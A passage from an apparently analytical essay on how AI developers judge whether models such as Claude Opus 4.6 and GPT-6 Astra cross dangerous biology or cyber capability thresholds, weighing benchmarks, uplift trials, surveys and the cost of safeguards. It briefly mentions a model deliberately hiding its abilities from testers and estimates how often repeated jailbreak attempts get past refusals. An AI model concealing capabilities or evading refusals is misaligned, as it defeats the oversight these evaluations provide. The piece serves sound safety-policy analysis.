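METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not give enough evidence to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This is better evidence than the survey, but Anthropic could not have had all of it when it decided to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi also supported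 the release but argued that the process behind it was "breaking down".

The tests of biological weapons capability were also less clear than Anthropic wanted. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a suite of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful in a trial with experts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the higher weapons threshold, partly because its advice still contained errors that would have made the resulting protocols fail.

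### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, based on further testing, it declared that Astra had reached the level.

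A benchmark alone could not have justified that declaration. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. That is the maximum score, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it also found and used two undisclosed flaws.

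Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the model's program run commands on the computer. This directly demonstrated abilities named in the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Inferring that Astra could attack "many" such systems still takes judgement, but the inference is modest because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended kinds of software.

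Astra's case differs from Opus 4's because a few genuine successes were enough to show that the capability was present and move Astra up, whereas no number of failures could have proved that Opus 4 was below its threshold.

OpenAI released Astra but initially limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. On tests that tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so the overall protection should be better. However, H in the decision rule has to be the harm that safeguards would actually prevent, rather than all the harm the model could cause.

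### Judging a model by the one before

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties if the new model is no stronger than one it has already assessed. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond its most capable model, and wrote in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. This comparison is quick and needs no absolute scale. But it carries over any mistake from the earlier assessment, and two models that are equal overall may differ in biology or cybersecurity.

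The method also can't rule out a capability in a model that is clearly stronger than its predecessors. For example, an earlier judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 could not settle the status of Mythos 5.2, because Mythos 5.2 did so much better on Anthropic's hard biology exercise. By then, Anthropic already applied the CB-1 safeguards to its leading models, so the difficult question concerned CB-2, the higher of its two weapons thresholds.

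### When no existing benchmark can reassure

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, predicted that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Models reach the ceilings of existing tests sooner each year, and harder tests may already be too easy by the time they are finished.

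The cases above fit this argument, but the prediction may be too broad. In November 2026, models still scored near the floor on METR's new tasks that depend on judgement. A low score on those tasks in mid-2027 could still be evidence that a model can't fully automate research. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can't help with weapons or cyberattacks.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the stronger claim that tests of behaviour can never set an upper limit on capability, because better tools or further training might always draw out more. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. After other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

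However, the decision rule requires only a sufficiently low probability that a capability is present, not proof that it is absent. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if testers are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, although they think current tests fall short. Their argument is stronger for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities its testers never found or deliberately hide its abilities from them. In that case, the developer has no good way to estimate the detection rate.

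The METR researcher considered three substitutes for benchmarks, each with serious weaknesses. Uplift studies measure the danger more directly, but they take months and can miss real effects. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate, the Active Site trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result would then lower a 10% prior probability that the threshold had been crossed to only about 7.5%.

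Forecasts and surveys are faster, but forecasters may know little about the newest models, and outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Experts overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial and underestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2026. Staff who use a model every day may also disagree widely. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

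Better survey design would remove some of these problems. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer such as "below 1%" or the freedom to give any percentage. These answer options would let staff express the low probabilities a release decision depends on, but wouldn't make their estimates accurate. METR doubts such estimates because its own trials found that software developers judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

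Outside assessors can examine private evidence and publish a summary. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 evidence, it found faults in the survey that a reader of Anthropic's summary could not have seen. But METR finished in late April, more than two months after the release, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Independent assessors also cannot learn more from a saturated benchmark than the company can.

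The researcher also pointed out that people who look for a reassuring measurement are assuming that the models are still safe. If capabilities keep growing, at some point an accurate test will fail to rule out a danger because the danger is real, and a better test would then give stronger evidence of it.

### What false alarms cost

Under a 2% rule, a developer applies safeguards to a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, even though they will probably be unnecessary. At exactly 2%, they would be unnecessary in 49 out of 50 cases. The policy is still right if the estimates of the safeguards' drawbacks and the potential harm are right, so an unnecessary precaution doesn't show that the developer made a bad decision. However, it does burden users who pose no danger.

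These costs are lower when safeguards apply more narrowly. The filters on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected false alarms to affect a small share of traffic and exempted vetted users from some of the filters. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two versions and restricted biology and cybersecurity only in the general one, Fable 5.1. Each measure reduces C, which lets the developer act on a smaller probability.

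Safeguards tend to disrupt more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A filter that stops a criminal from finding a flaw may also stop the engineer who would have fixed it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks, and work with no obvious connection to security. If these interruptions harm defenders enough, justifying the safeguards will take a higher probability that the model has the capability than it would in biology.

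The developer can also match the response to the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm. Filters have a downside of 5 units and would prevent 900 units of harm, so they are worth using if the probability is above about 0.6%. Withholding the model as well has a further downside of 20 units and would prevent the remaining 100, so it is worth doing only above 20%. At 2.4%, the developer should release the model with filters. This helps explain why "cannot rule out" has usually led developers to add safeguards instead of cancelling a release. The calculation assumes that the weights are not public, so the developer can still withdraw the model or tighten the filters later.

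The harm from delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. A delay of a few weeks does users little harm if an older model can do most of their work, but the company can lose its lead over competitors, and managers may press testers to resolve doubts in favour of release.

If developers warn with every new model that they can't rule out a danger, and no harm follows, the public and the developers' own staff may also stop paying attention. The absence of harm is only weak evidence that a warning was false, since the safeguards may have worked. To find out whether the model has the dangerous capability, a developer has to keep testing it after release. Anthropic said it would do so for Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. But a provisional classification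 can become permanent without a deadline or a stated test for resolving it.

The wording of the warnings makes this worse, because "cannot rule out" can describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance, which call for different responses. If a developer published even a rough probability with each warning, readers could check over many releases whether the warnings came true about as often as predicted.
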